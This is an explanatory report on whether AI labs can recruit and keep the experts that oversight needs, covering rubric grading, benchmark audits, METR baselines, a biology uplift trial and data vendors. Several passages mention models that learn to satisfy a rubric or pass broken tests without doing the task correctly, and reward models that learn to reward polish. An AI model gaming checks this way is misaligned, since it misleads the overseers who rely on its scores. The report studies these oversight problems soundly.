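# Can safety-oriented AI labs recruit and keep the human experts that oversight requires?

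## What human expertise does the oversight of advanced AI depend on?

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it can do and whether it behaves as intended, and correcting it where it does not. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much of this work with software, but they need a standard to measure against, and for most serious uses that standard comes from people. Domain experts are qualified in a field other than AI, such as medicine, law or physics, and produce training data for models or judge what the models write. Safety specialists work mainly on the safety of AI systems, and include evaluators, safeguards analysts and alignment researchers, who study how to make systems act as intended. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, name safety as part of their mission. Whether they can hire and keep enough experts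 of both kinds directly affects how far anyone can rely on their checks.

### From one dose of potassium to a release

Suppose a clinical pharmacist, under contract to a data vendor (a company that recruits people to produce training and test data for AI labs), reviews a model's advice on treating a hospital patient with low blood potassium. Clinicians correct this every day, usually without trouble, but even a small dosing error can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model recommends a textbook dose, but the pharmacist marks the answer down because the patient's kidneys are failing, so potassium will accumulate, and because the answer leaves out magnesium, without which the potassium level may not recover.

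The mark goes into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when human or automated feedback shapes its behaviour. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford and now grades medical answers through the vendor Mercor. Mercor's experts grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and training then pushes the model towards answers that earn good grades. Training shifts the model's internal settings a little without storing a copy of the pharmacist's remark, and with enough such marks the model becomes more likely to ask about kidneys when another patient's potassium is low.

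The same judgement can also be used to test models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians' reviews become rubrics and evaluation criteria, which the company's researchers use to measure where models are improving and where they still fall short. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that when OpenAI opened its Health feature to users across the United States, executives pointed to physician-led testing and said that its latest models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time. But OpenAI's account of the physicians' work gives no score below which the company would hold a model back, so outsiders cannot tell whether the expert judgement that informed the release could also have stopped it.

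Pharmacists can still catch serious errors in AI medical advice. In *Don’t stop the heart*, a June 2026 preprint, a panel of clinicians wrote 20 potassium cases and gave each one three times to GPT-5-chat, a 2025 model. The model gave appropriate recommendations 45% of the time, and 65% once the researchers supplied the panel's own dosing principles. It expressed high confidence in every response. Newer models may well do better, but products in use still make errors. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a pharmacist's study that found a dangerously high dose of a heart medication in advice from OpenEvidence, a search tool for physicians. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports similar findings by Doximity about general-purpose models, but Doximity sells a competing dose checker,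 so its figures deserve some caution.

### What the experts do

Labs give domain experts other jobs besides grading. The oldest and simplest is writing the answer that the system should have given, which the system then learns to imitate. When an answer strikes Chiao as misleading or alarmist, she writes a safer one. The expert has to know both the subject and the reader, since a worried parent and a physician with an intake form need different answers about the same fever. If the expert is wrong, the system learns the mistake along with the confident tone and repeats it to users.

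A rater compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one, which takes less time than writing a reply. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) explains that developers may use many such choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Software engineers make such comparisons for Anthropic's coding tool without knowing which version of the model they are judging, according to IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. A rater who cannot check the substance of the replies will still pick one, probably for its length, polish or tone. The data does not mark these choices as guesses, and the reward model then learns to reward polish.

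A rubric states the reasons for the choice. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test conversations. Each line has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note on whether the answer met the criterion. An invented rubric for the potassium patient might give 5 points for asking about kidney function, 5 for choosing the right route (by mouth or into a vein) and minus 10 for an infusion fast enough to be dangerous. An answer that does all three scores zero. If the expert who wrote the rubric had not thought of the infusion rate, the same answer would score the full 10 points, and training would reinforce it. Because another model can apply the finished rubric to thousands of answers, one expert's omission affects many more answers than a single bad grade does.

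Rubrics are also hard to write when experts disagree. The potassium researchers asked 54 outside clinicians about the panel's recommended treatment, and those clinicians agreed, strongly or somewhat, in only 66.8% of the cases they evaluated. So a rubric may present one panel's habits as settled practice. Mercor had an extreme version of this problem when it hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the attempt failed because people differ about what is funny. Medicine is far less subjective than comedy, but a good rubric writer still has to distinguish fact from local custom.

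Test questions need to be written by someone who knows where practice differs from the textbook. Course examinations are an easy source of questions, but models do well on them. Researchers at the University of the Pacific gave five models 227 infectious-disease questions from a pharmacy course, and all scored about 90%, according to UA.News' *Five AI models score about 90% on pharmacy questions*. The researchers marked the answers right or wrong but did not check the explanations for clinical safety. An earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench, tested potassium dosing with a single rule, a gap that the clinicians' 20 cases were meant to expose. Most of the difficulty seems to lie outside pharmacology. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers from i.AI, a unit of the British government, ran a medication-review system on the records of 277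 real patients. The system failed mainly because it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient and misunderstood how care works in practice, rather than because it lacked drug knowledge, so someone who knew only the guidelines would write questions that such a system passes.

Specialists also look at how a model reached its answer. In *User Beware*, a case series on antibiotic dosing in kidney patients, six investigators checked whether six chatbots used the proper equations, whether their citations were genuine, and whether their answers included uncertainty. They also repeated prompts, because a model fails if it gives a sound dose once and a different one the next time.

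Evaluators must also decide what counts as a good score. A human baseline is the measured performance of qualified people on the same task, and whoever sets it must decide who is qualified, how long they get and what tools they may use. Depending on those choices, the same useful model can look superhuman against hurried generalists or poor against a committee of specialists given a week. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and the internet, but without AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their replies with those of several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. This is a company's report on its own product, and the format probably suits the model, since few doctors write long messages to strangers as part of their job. Even so, the conditions were fairly generous to the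 physicians.

Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model fail or cause harm, requires the rarest knowledge. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Energy's laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret setting and learn whether language models could add to nuclear risks. A layperson who gets a model to produce what looks like a weapon design cannot tell whether it would work, and so may raise an alarm over nonsense or, worse, miss the one correct detail that a weapons programme lacks. The people who can tell the difference hold security clearances, and a lab cannot recruit them just by advertising.

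### How the crowd gave way to specialists

Labs did not always look for such people. Anthropic's 2022 work on human feedback, which Chalkidis treats as the main documentation behind the first Claude, relied on crowdworkers, who were hired online for general tasks rather than for a professional qualification. This was reasonable for the models of that time, because an ordinary careful reader can see that a reply is rude, off the point or plainly false. As models improved, more of the remaining faults were ones that only a specialist such as a pharmacist or a tax lawyer would notice, and demand shifted towards experts. By February 2026 Mercor was working with tens of thousands of experts, and Gold reported that Mercor's clients most often wanted software engineers, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning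 fellowships* describes how Anthropic now also brings in researchers with doctorates for months at a time to build datasets and tests.

It is hard to say how far specialists have replaced crowdworkers. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five developers and found that it mostly explains how raters compare answers, with little detail on how developers select and train the raters. Developers have also replaced some human feedback with model feedback, so a fall in the number of crowdworkers does not necessarily mean an equal rise in specialists.

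### Safety specialists

A pharmacist can say that a dose is dangerous, but a safety specialist has to judge whether three dangerous doses in a thousand answers should delay a release, whether the test cases resemble what users ask, and whether the model has learned to satisfy the rubric without learning to dose correctly. The specialist builds an evaluation from the experts' grades, answers and attacks, then works out what the results imply for training, safeguards or release. Anthropic's Safeguards team, in guidance to applicants for research grants on user wellbeing, asked for tests that define a pass and a fail, involve clinical and subject-matter experts in design and validation, and check for excessive caution as well as harm. Neither group could meet these requirements alone, because they call for both a clinician's knowledge of what harm looks like in a patient and a safety specialist's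 knowledge of how a test can mislead.

Medical experts and safety specialists belong to different labour markets. The medical profession trains and licenses large numbers of people for its own purposes, and a lab can hire some of them part-time. The lab competes for a pharmacist's time mainly with hospitals. No comparable profession trains or licenses safety specialists. They learn much of their craft within AI research, few organisations can make full use of it, and many of their tasks require access to unreleased models. A lab competes for them with other labs and with its own teams that make the same models more capable.

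Anthropic's 2025 job advertisement *Data Operations Manager, Knowledge* shows where the two markets meet. Anthropic wanted a salaried manager to build relationships with specialist contractors and vendors, and to commission data for teams that included Safeguards and the Frontier Red Team. A lab can therefore have plenty of physicians available but too few people to interpret their grades, a shortage that paying Mercor more would not fix.

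### When the checker falls behind

All of this assumes that the expert can recognise a wrong answer, an assumption that weakens as models improve. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the model errs with probability m and the expert with probability e, independently of each other. When they disagree, the probability that the model is wrong is m(1−e) / [m(1−e) + e(1−m)]. If the model errs 30% of the time and the expert 10%, that probability is about 79%, and the expert's corrections mostly help. If the model's error rate falls to 5%, the probability is about 32%, and an expert who overrules the model at every disagreement will more often than not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Real cases are messier, and experts can look things up, but it is clear enough that overruling the model becomes less useful as the model improves. The physicians' panel at OpenAI suggests that for some written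 health advice, models may be close to the point where experts' corrections do more harm than good.

The volume of AI work also makes oversight harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. One idea is to have a second model point out flaws for a person to confirm, and another is to split a long piece of work into steps small enough to judge. Researchers have begun to test such AI-assisted checking. These methods change what experts do but still require them, because testing whether the assisted verdicts are right takes cases where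 a qualified person already knows the answer.

### What makes a lab "safety-oriented"

Here, a safety-oriented lab means a developer of frontier models (the most capable of their time) that names safety as part of its mission. Anthropic qualifies because its advertisement says it wants AI "to be safe and beneficial for our users and for society as a whole". This definition relies on how a lab describes itself, and a developer with no such mission statement could test its models more thoroughly than one that has it. Outsiders also can't neatly separate safety work from other work. Anthropic told applicants that the manager's projects would "push the boundaries of AI safety and capability research", and in Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager, Horizons* the same kind of post serves the Alignment Science team as well as the coding and computer use teams. The pharmacist's grades make a model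 both safer and easier to sell to hospitals. The number of experts a lab engages is therefore weak evidence of how much oversight it does.

Oversight requires a lab to recruit experts, keep them, and give them the time and authority to do the work, and a lab can manage one of these without the others. OpenAI counts more than 260 physicians in its network and more than 700,000 reviewed responses, which is good evidence of recruitment. But the average of about 2,700 responses per physician would be the same whether a few dozen veterans did most of the reviewing or hundreds of people passed through and left, so it isn't evidence of retention. Authority is harder still to observe. A man in Florida has sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung, and Fierce Healthcare reported that he wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators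 find it safe. In its account of the physicians' work, OpenAI did not describe them as having the power to halt the product.

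## Has oversight already run short of qualified people?

If oversight is short of qualified people, some tests should be missing, and others should be faulty because nobody competent had time to check them. Most labs publish too little about their testing for outsiders to tell whether this is happening. In a few cases, however, outsiders can count how much human work went into a test or how much was left out.

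### Five tasks out of 31

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a qualified person takes, so METR needs this human baseline for every task. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the other 26. The previous suite had only 14 tasks that long, but six of them had measured times.

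To make a baseline, METR has someone with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the task in the same computer environment as the AI agent. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper on the method, METR records the person's screen and voice so that reviewers can catch cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The researchers kept 286 of about 460 attempts, dropping failures, attempts on tasks the paper did not use, and attempts that broke the rules, for instance by using forbidden AI tools. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate the length. For HCAST, the collection that supplied all 73 tasks added in January, the estimate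 is a forecast by the task's creator, according to *Think Fast* (2026). Even the measured times may be too short for an ordinary professional, because only successful attempts count and the slowest people are probably the most likely to give up.

The guesses matter because the long tasks separate the strongest models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It calculates such intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so if the estimators guessed too low on most of the 26 tasks, the interval would not reflect the error. The models get plenty of attempts at the long tasks, about 250 each at the eight runs per task that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives as typical.

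Filling the gap looks cheap. Three eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take 624 hours, or about $94,000 at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour. The true cost would be higher, because some tasks take longer than eight hours, reviewers have to watch the recordings, and some attempts will fail. If only one attempt in three succeeds and METR wants three successes per task, the total rises to 1,872 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person, and costs about $281,000. It seems very unlikely that a sum this small is preventing the field from making a proper measurement.

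One person can't do that year's work, however, because each attempt at a task needs someone who knows the field and hasn't seen the task before. *Think Fast* counts 563 attempts by 140 people in the HCAST data, or about four each. At that rate, even the smaller version, with 78 attempts, needs about 20 people, each of whom has to find four full days and work without AI tools that they may well use every day at work. METR has found many more people than that before, but mostly for shorter work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took its contractors eight hours or less.

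So the missing baselines look more like a problem of finding and scheduling people than of paying them, though METR gave no reason when it announced the numbers. It also did not separate the tasks nobody tried from those people tried and failed. If people tried and failed most of the 26, METR may have plenty of people available but too few who are skilled enough. Or METR may have considered the estimates adequate and preferred to work on building new tasks.

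Pay may still matter because it affects how hard people try. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, reports that METR plays down its data on how reliably people finish tasks, because the participants had poor incentives to complete long ones. The post proposes comparing models with those people anyway, and defining a model's horizon as the task length at which it stops being more reliable than they are. The result depends heavily on how hard the people tried. A related post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure is 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. Its author concedes that METR needs better human baselines, but argues that the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026. Either way, data from a tired engineer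 who gives up after five hours is nearly as misleading as a guess, and a larger bonus might have produced better data.

### Errors that reviewers let through

Mathematics and software offer a different kind of evidence, because experts did the work but it turned out to contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. On 12 June, the institute released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350. The review covered the whole benchmark, so 42% is the rate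 for the full set. The true rate may be higher, since a review that finds this many errors has probably missed a few.

Epoch AI does not explain what caused the errors. But reviewers could fix more than nine in ten of the faulty problems, and Epoch published the fixes a month after its notice, so people able to correct the mathematics were available once someone knew where to look. The original vetting more likely lacked time than qualified people. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch several hours to solve, and a reviewer who wants an independent answer has to solve it too. A reviewer who only reads the author's solution and finds it plausible finishes much sooner. Both reviews look the same until other people recheck the problem, so incentives matter as much as time.

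Mathematicians can check AI systems' answers thoroughly, but this takes many of them. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to referee AI systems' answers to ten research questions from a project called First Proof, according to the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. That is 60 person-days of work, or six per question. At that rate, checking answers to FrontierMath's 350 problems would take 2,100 person-days. Refereeing a proof is harder than checking a numerical answer, so this overstates the need, but even a tenth of that figure would be most of a working year for one mathematician, and no single mathematician knows all the branches of mathematics involved.

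There is much less reason to suspect a shortage in software, where engineers are plentiful and labs already work with many of them. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, asks a model to fix a reported fault from a public software project, then checks the result with hidden tests taken from the project's own history. In 2024 OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

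That figure is weak evidence about the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the audited ones after a strong model kept failing them, and such problems are more likely to have broken tests. The audit does show that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, had flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so any fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not mention at all.

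OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and two parallel reviews examined only those, not the other 445. In one, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

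Broken tests can also make a model look better than it is. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of the broken tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. This matters for oversight because OpenAI uses such results in decisions about deployment and safety.

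Three reviewers per problem let so much through in 2024 probably because the job was badly set up, rather than because there were too few of them. The original programmers wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, in a project whose members could ask each other what they meant. A reviewer who reads such a test afterwards has to imagine every correct solution that it would reject, which is much harder than explaining why a given solution failed. By 2026 OpenAI could give reviewers the easier job, using tasks that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, and it has called private authorship by experts resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The makers of these coding benchmarks had saved expert time at the start by collecting existing tests, but checking those tests for problems then took thousands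 of reviews.

### A trial slower than the models

Some questions about risk need people as subjects as well as judges. Learning whether a chatbot helps untrained people do dangerous biology requires watching untrained people work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no human guidance beyond safety training, and the assessors did not know who had used a model. The developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were off.

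Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but the interval includes both a large hindrance and more than a doubling of the success rate. On cell culture, the easiest task reported, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, they estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also seemed to help people get further through the procedures. A fair summary of the main result is that the models gave novices no substantial help, but the trial doesn't show that they gave none.

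Recruiting novices was easier than running the trial. Each participant was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for a total of nearly 24,000 hours, or about 38 times what METR's missing baselines would take. The trial also needed a biosafety level 2 laboratory, for work with moderately hazardous agents, and people qualified to design the tasks, keep beginners safe and judge the cultures. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions to count as following the plan, and only nine completed the core sequence. At the same completion rate, halving the width of the interval (on a logarithmic scale) would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 600.

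The models had changed again by the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended on 22 August 2025. In METR's January table, o3, which OpenAI released a few months before the trial began, has a time horizon of 121 minutes, compared with 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out between the trial and the paper. These figures are based on software tasks and may be a poor guide to how well a model helps in the laboratory, but they suggest how outdated the result was when it was published. More biologists could not have shortened the trial's eight weeks by much, because cells take time to grow, though more people might have shortened the six months that followed. A lab that has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for either stage.

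### Who did the judging?

Little is known about the labs' own raters, so the best large sample comes from academic research on language. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. These are tasks in which people label, rate or write text for research, including rating a model's answers. The papers stated the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but that figure includes tasks that needed no special knowledge. Excluding those, the share of tasks with no stated expertise was 34% in 2018–2021 and 20% in 2022–2025. For these tasks, readers can't tell whether a specialist did work that may have needed one.

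Papers were worse at reporting pay. They gave no information about it for 62.5% of tasks in the earlier period and 36.7% in the later one, and even recently they stated a rate for under a third of tasks. They mentioned training even less often, for 18.7% of tasks over the whole period. Papers that use people to evaluate models also report less about those people than papers that build datasets do, which is unfortunate because evaluation is closest to oversight.

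The same survey offers some evidence against a general shortage. The share of tasks with highly expert annotators almost doubled, from 19.2% to 37.2%, while crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% to 25.0%. Researchers who wanted specialists evidently found more of them. But "highly expert" can mean a linguist or a language researcher labelling text in their own field, and the share of tasks that researchers annotated themselves for their own papers rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. They can't so easily do the annotation themselves when it requires a cardiologist's knowledge.

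These figures are rough. Kunilovskaya and colleagues extracted them with a language model, after checking it against 41 hand-coded papers. Expertise was among the hardest things to code. Two people reading the same paper agreed on the level only 52% of the time, and the model did about as well. The hand-coded set was small because it took about €6,300 of staff time. At the same cost per paper, coding all 1,603 by hand would have cost roughly €246,000, compared with the €8,300 they spent using the model.

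### Too few hours, or too few people?

A shortage of expert hours is fairly well established. METR's long tasks lack human completion times, FrontierMath's problems needed a second vetting, and the coding benchmarks needed far more checking before anyone relied on them. A shortage of experts is a stronger claim, and none of the three organisations, in reporting these problems, mentions looking for qualified people and failing to find them. METR's case fits such a shortage best, because collecting the missing times would cost so little that something other than money must have prevented it, though that could as easily have been other priorities. The coding audits fit it worst, because OpenAI had enough engineers for thousands of reviews and the errors came from how the benchmarks' makers had put the tests together.

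Building a fair test is mainly the work of evaluators, and none of these counts includes them. A benchmark can have six engineers for every problem even though nobody checked at the outset whether tests written for one purpose would work for another. A real shortage of evaluators or domain experts would show up in unfilled posts, specialists who decline the work, or pay rates that keep rising without bringing in more people, rather than in these counts.

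## How do labs find and engage domain experts?

A lab that wants a pharmacist's judgement can order the work from a data vendor, run its own programme of outside experts, or employ pharmacists directly. The large developers seem to rely mainly on vendors, though some combine these approaches. The choice affects how soon the work starts, how well anyone checks it, and how much the lab knows about the experts.

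### Through a data vendor

The lab first specifies the data it wants, such as several thousand graded answers about hospital medication. The vendor turns this into tasks, finds and trains people to do them, checks their work and delivers the data. But vendors sell different services. In *Mercor*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, Kim (2026) reports that Mercor makes most of its money by billing clients for contractors' hours. On some projects its contractors log in to the client's own tools, such as Slack. A rival, Invisible Technologies, handles everything from splitting up the work to delivering the labelled dataset.

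Applicants to Mercor create a profile, choose a listing and talk on video for 20 minutes with an AI voice agent. The agent goes through the applicant's CV, asks about particular skills and follows up on the answers. For some roles, applicants first do a written exercise in which they analyse a model's answers with a rubric, which is much closer to the job. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. A pass also counts for other compatible roles, so a physician doesn't have to prove her diagnostic reasoning again for every project.

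Mercor's founders began by matching Indian developers with American start-ups through WhatsApp and spreadsheets. They could not keep up, so they automated the interviews. By February 2025 the company had conducted more than 100,000 of them. At 20 minutes each, that would take one interviewer roughly 17 years of full-time work, and Mercor had only about 50 people not long before.

A twenty-minute interview is probably enough to expose someone who knows nothing about kidney function, but it is a much weaker test of whether a pharmacist will notice the missing magnesium in the two-hundredth answer of the week. Retakes weaken the test further. An unqualified applicant with a 10% chance of passing by luck, for example, would have a 34% chance over four independent attempts if Mercor counts the best one. Retakes also give qualified people who had a bad day another chance, so they may be worth having,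 but they leave more of the screening to whoever reviews the work later. Kim argues that Mercor's vetting improves as the company learns how the people it placed perform. That seems plausible, but Mercor can't learn this way how the people it turned down would have performed, so it may keep rejecting good graders who interview badly.

Successful applicants then go through identity and background checks, sign a confidentiality agreement that also assigns their intellectual property, and set up tax and payment details. The identity check confirms that the physician is who she claims to be, but it can't confirm that she graded without help from a colleague or a chatbot.

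Safety-oriented labs use the same vendors as other AI labs. In July 2025 Mercor claimed all of the top five AI labs as clients, and Kim lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among Mercor's customers. Surge AI, with a network of about a million annotators, has disclosed Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as clients. Another vendor, Turing, moved into AI training after OpenAI hired it to help train models that write code. A lab's mission therefore gives it little advantage when it recruits through vendors, because the mission can attract only experts who know which lab they are working for. The same expert may also grade answers for a competitor the following month.

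### Project Marlin

Marlin, a project that the vendor Snorkel AI ran for Anthropic, shows what the work looks like after onboarding. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026), the original report, draws on interviews with contractors and on Snorkel's written guidelines. Anthropic was using feedback from about 1,000 software engineers to improve Claude Code, its coding tool.

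For each task, the engineer picks a public code repository from a list of thousands and prepares a pull request (a proposed change, such as a new feature or a bug fix). She writes a prompt explaining what the model should do, and two models each return code. She chooses the version she prefers and writes follow-up prompts to test how the models handle the conversation so far. The submission then goes through what Business Insider calls Snorkel's approval layer. Two contractors said a task took about an hour, although some submissions needed more back-and-forth before Snorkel approved them.

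Some of these choices are much harder than others. In one task, the models had to reorganise how a system stored information about its own runs, without changing what the system did. An experienced engineer can judge much of this work by reading the two versions. In another, the models had to fix a security weakness in how MLflow, an open-source machine learning platform, downloads Python packages. The fix had to block injected commands while still accepting legitimate installation options. To judge it properly, the engineer has to try to break both versions. Her hour also has to cover finding the repository and writing the prompt, and if she runs short of time, she will have to guess which version is better.

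The guidelines asked contractors to invent situations in which developers might use Claude Code, so the engineers evidently knew the product. One contractor thought the purpose was to get the model to write simpler, more maintainable code. But they did not know which versions of the model they were comparing. Hiding the versions is good experimental practice, because an engineer who knows which model is newer may expect it to write better code. It also keeps her from knowing how much a fault matters. If both models leave the same security hole open, she can't tell whether she has found a problem in an early experiment or in a tool that thousands of companies already use.

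Neither Anthropic nor Snorkel responded to Business Insider, so the account rests on the contractors and the guidelines. It doesn't show whether a second engineer ever repeated a comparison. A reviewer can quickly see whether a prompt is detailed, but checking the engineer's choice means redoing most of the work, as it does with FrontierMath's problems. Some vendors now use AI for part of the checking. In Sacra's interview *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, an operations manager describes using Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to automate quality control. That may catch careless submissions, but an AI checker could have the same weaknesses as the models that the data is meant to correct.

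If each of Marlin's engineers did one task, the total would be about 1,000 hours. Snorkel could collect those hours one at a time from people with other commitments, whereas METR's baselines take a day.

### Anthropic's outside experts

Anthropic also deals with some outside experts more directly. Its 2026 job posting for a *Program Operations Manager, Human Data* describes a team that works with clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists, philosophers and others. A research team tells the manager which experts it needs ready for work. Once an expert has accepted an offer, the manager sets up accounts, gives access to collaboration tools and internal systems, and answers questions, mostly over Slack and email. The manager also tracks who has access to what and reconciles Anthropic's records with those of an "external workforce partner".

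Anthropic does not name the partner in the posting. The partner probably handles the experts' contracts and pay, so the formal arrangement may be much like the vendor's. But in practice Anthropic's own staff bring the experts in and hear from them when something goes wrong. A pharmacist who thinks a rubric is dangerous can write to someone at the lab, although the posting gives that staff member no say over the rubric.

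The manager reports every week on the number of experts, how long new ones take to become productive, how much support they need and which domains they cover. It makes sense to track more than headcount, because fifty lawyers waiting for logins add to it without doing any work, and a programme with 200 experts may still lack anyone who understands dosing in kidney failure. But none of the four measures shows whether the experts judge correctly or how long they stay.

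The manager hired through a second posting, Anthropic's *Product Management, Human Data Platform*, would track data quality scores, the time it takes to launch a new project, and measurable effects on models' evaluation scores. Anthropic also builds interfaces for its vendors, and wants the manager to sit in on sessions with vendors and crowdworkers to see what hinders them. A lab that owns the interface can decide what raters see and what it records about each judgement, even if it has never met them. The target for evaluation scores suits training better than oversight, because an expert who discovers that a model confidently gives dangerous advice has done something valuable even if no score goes up.

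Job postings are decent evidence of what a company wanted and how it planned to organise the work. They don't show how many experts took part, whether the company filled the post, or whether the systems described ever worked. The list of professions may be complete or just a few attractive examples. The job board removed the operations posting on 2 June 2026, perhaps because Anthropic had hired someone or had dropped the idea. The unflattering parts are the most credible. Anthropic told applicants that the processes were "still being built" and that the volume of work was exposing gaps nobody had seen before. A company has little reason to invent such problems in an advertisement, so the programme was probably growing faster than its administration. The claim that the experts affect how safely Claude behaves deserves less weight, because it also helps to attract applicants.

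OpenAI's physician network may be something similar for medicine, but its size doesn't show who recruits the physicians or holds their contracts. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the vendors' client lists show that the parent companies buy this kind of work, but they don't show how the labs divide it between vendors and their own staff.

### Tutors on the payroll at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hires many of its experts itself and calls them AI tutors. It is not a safety-oriented lab in the sense defined earlier, since its mission, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok*, is to advance human comprehension and capabilities. But it is a useful test of whether employing experts gives a lab a steadier supply of them.

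On the evening of 12 September 2025, xAI told its annotation team, the largest team in the company, that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, who did broad tasks such as annotating videos. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes the email telling them that their "employment" would end. They lost access to the company's systems at once, though xAI said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) puts the number at 500 or more, a figure from Business Insider, which had seen internal messages. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to its own post about hiring. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) adds that the team's Slack channel shrank within hours from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000, which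 fits the reported number.

Around the same time, xAI tested its tutors in subjects such as medicine, finance and coding, and in safety work such as red teaming its chatbot, Grok. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that more than 100 workers responded with questions and concerns. Testing tutors on these subjects after hiring them suggests that xAI did not have a good record of what they knew.

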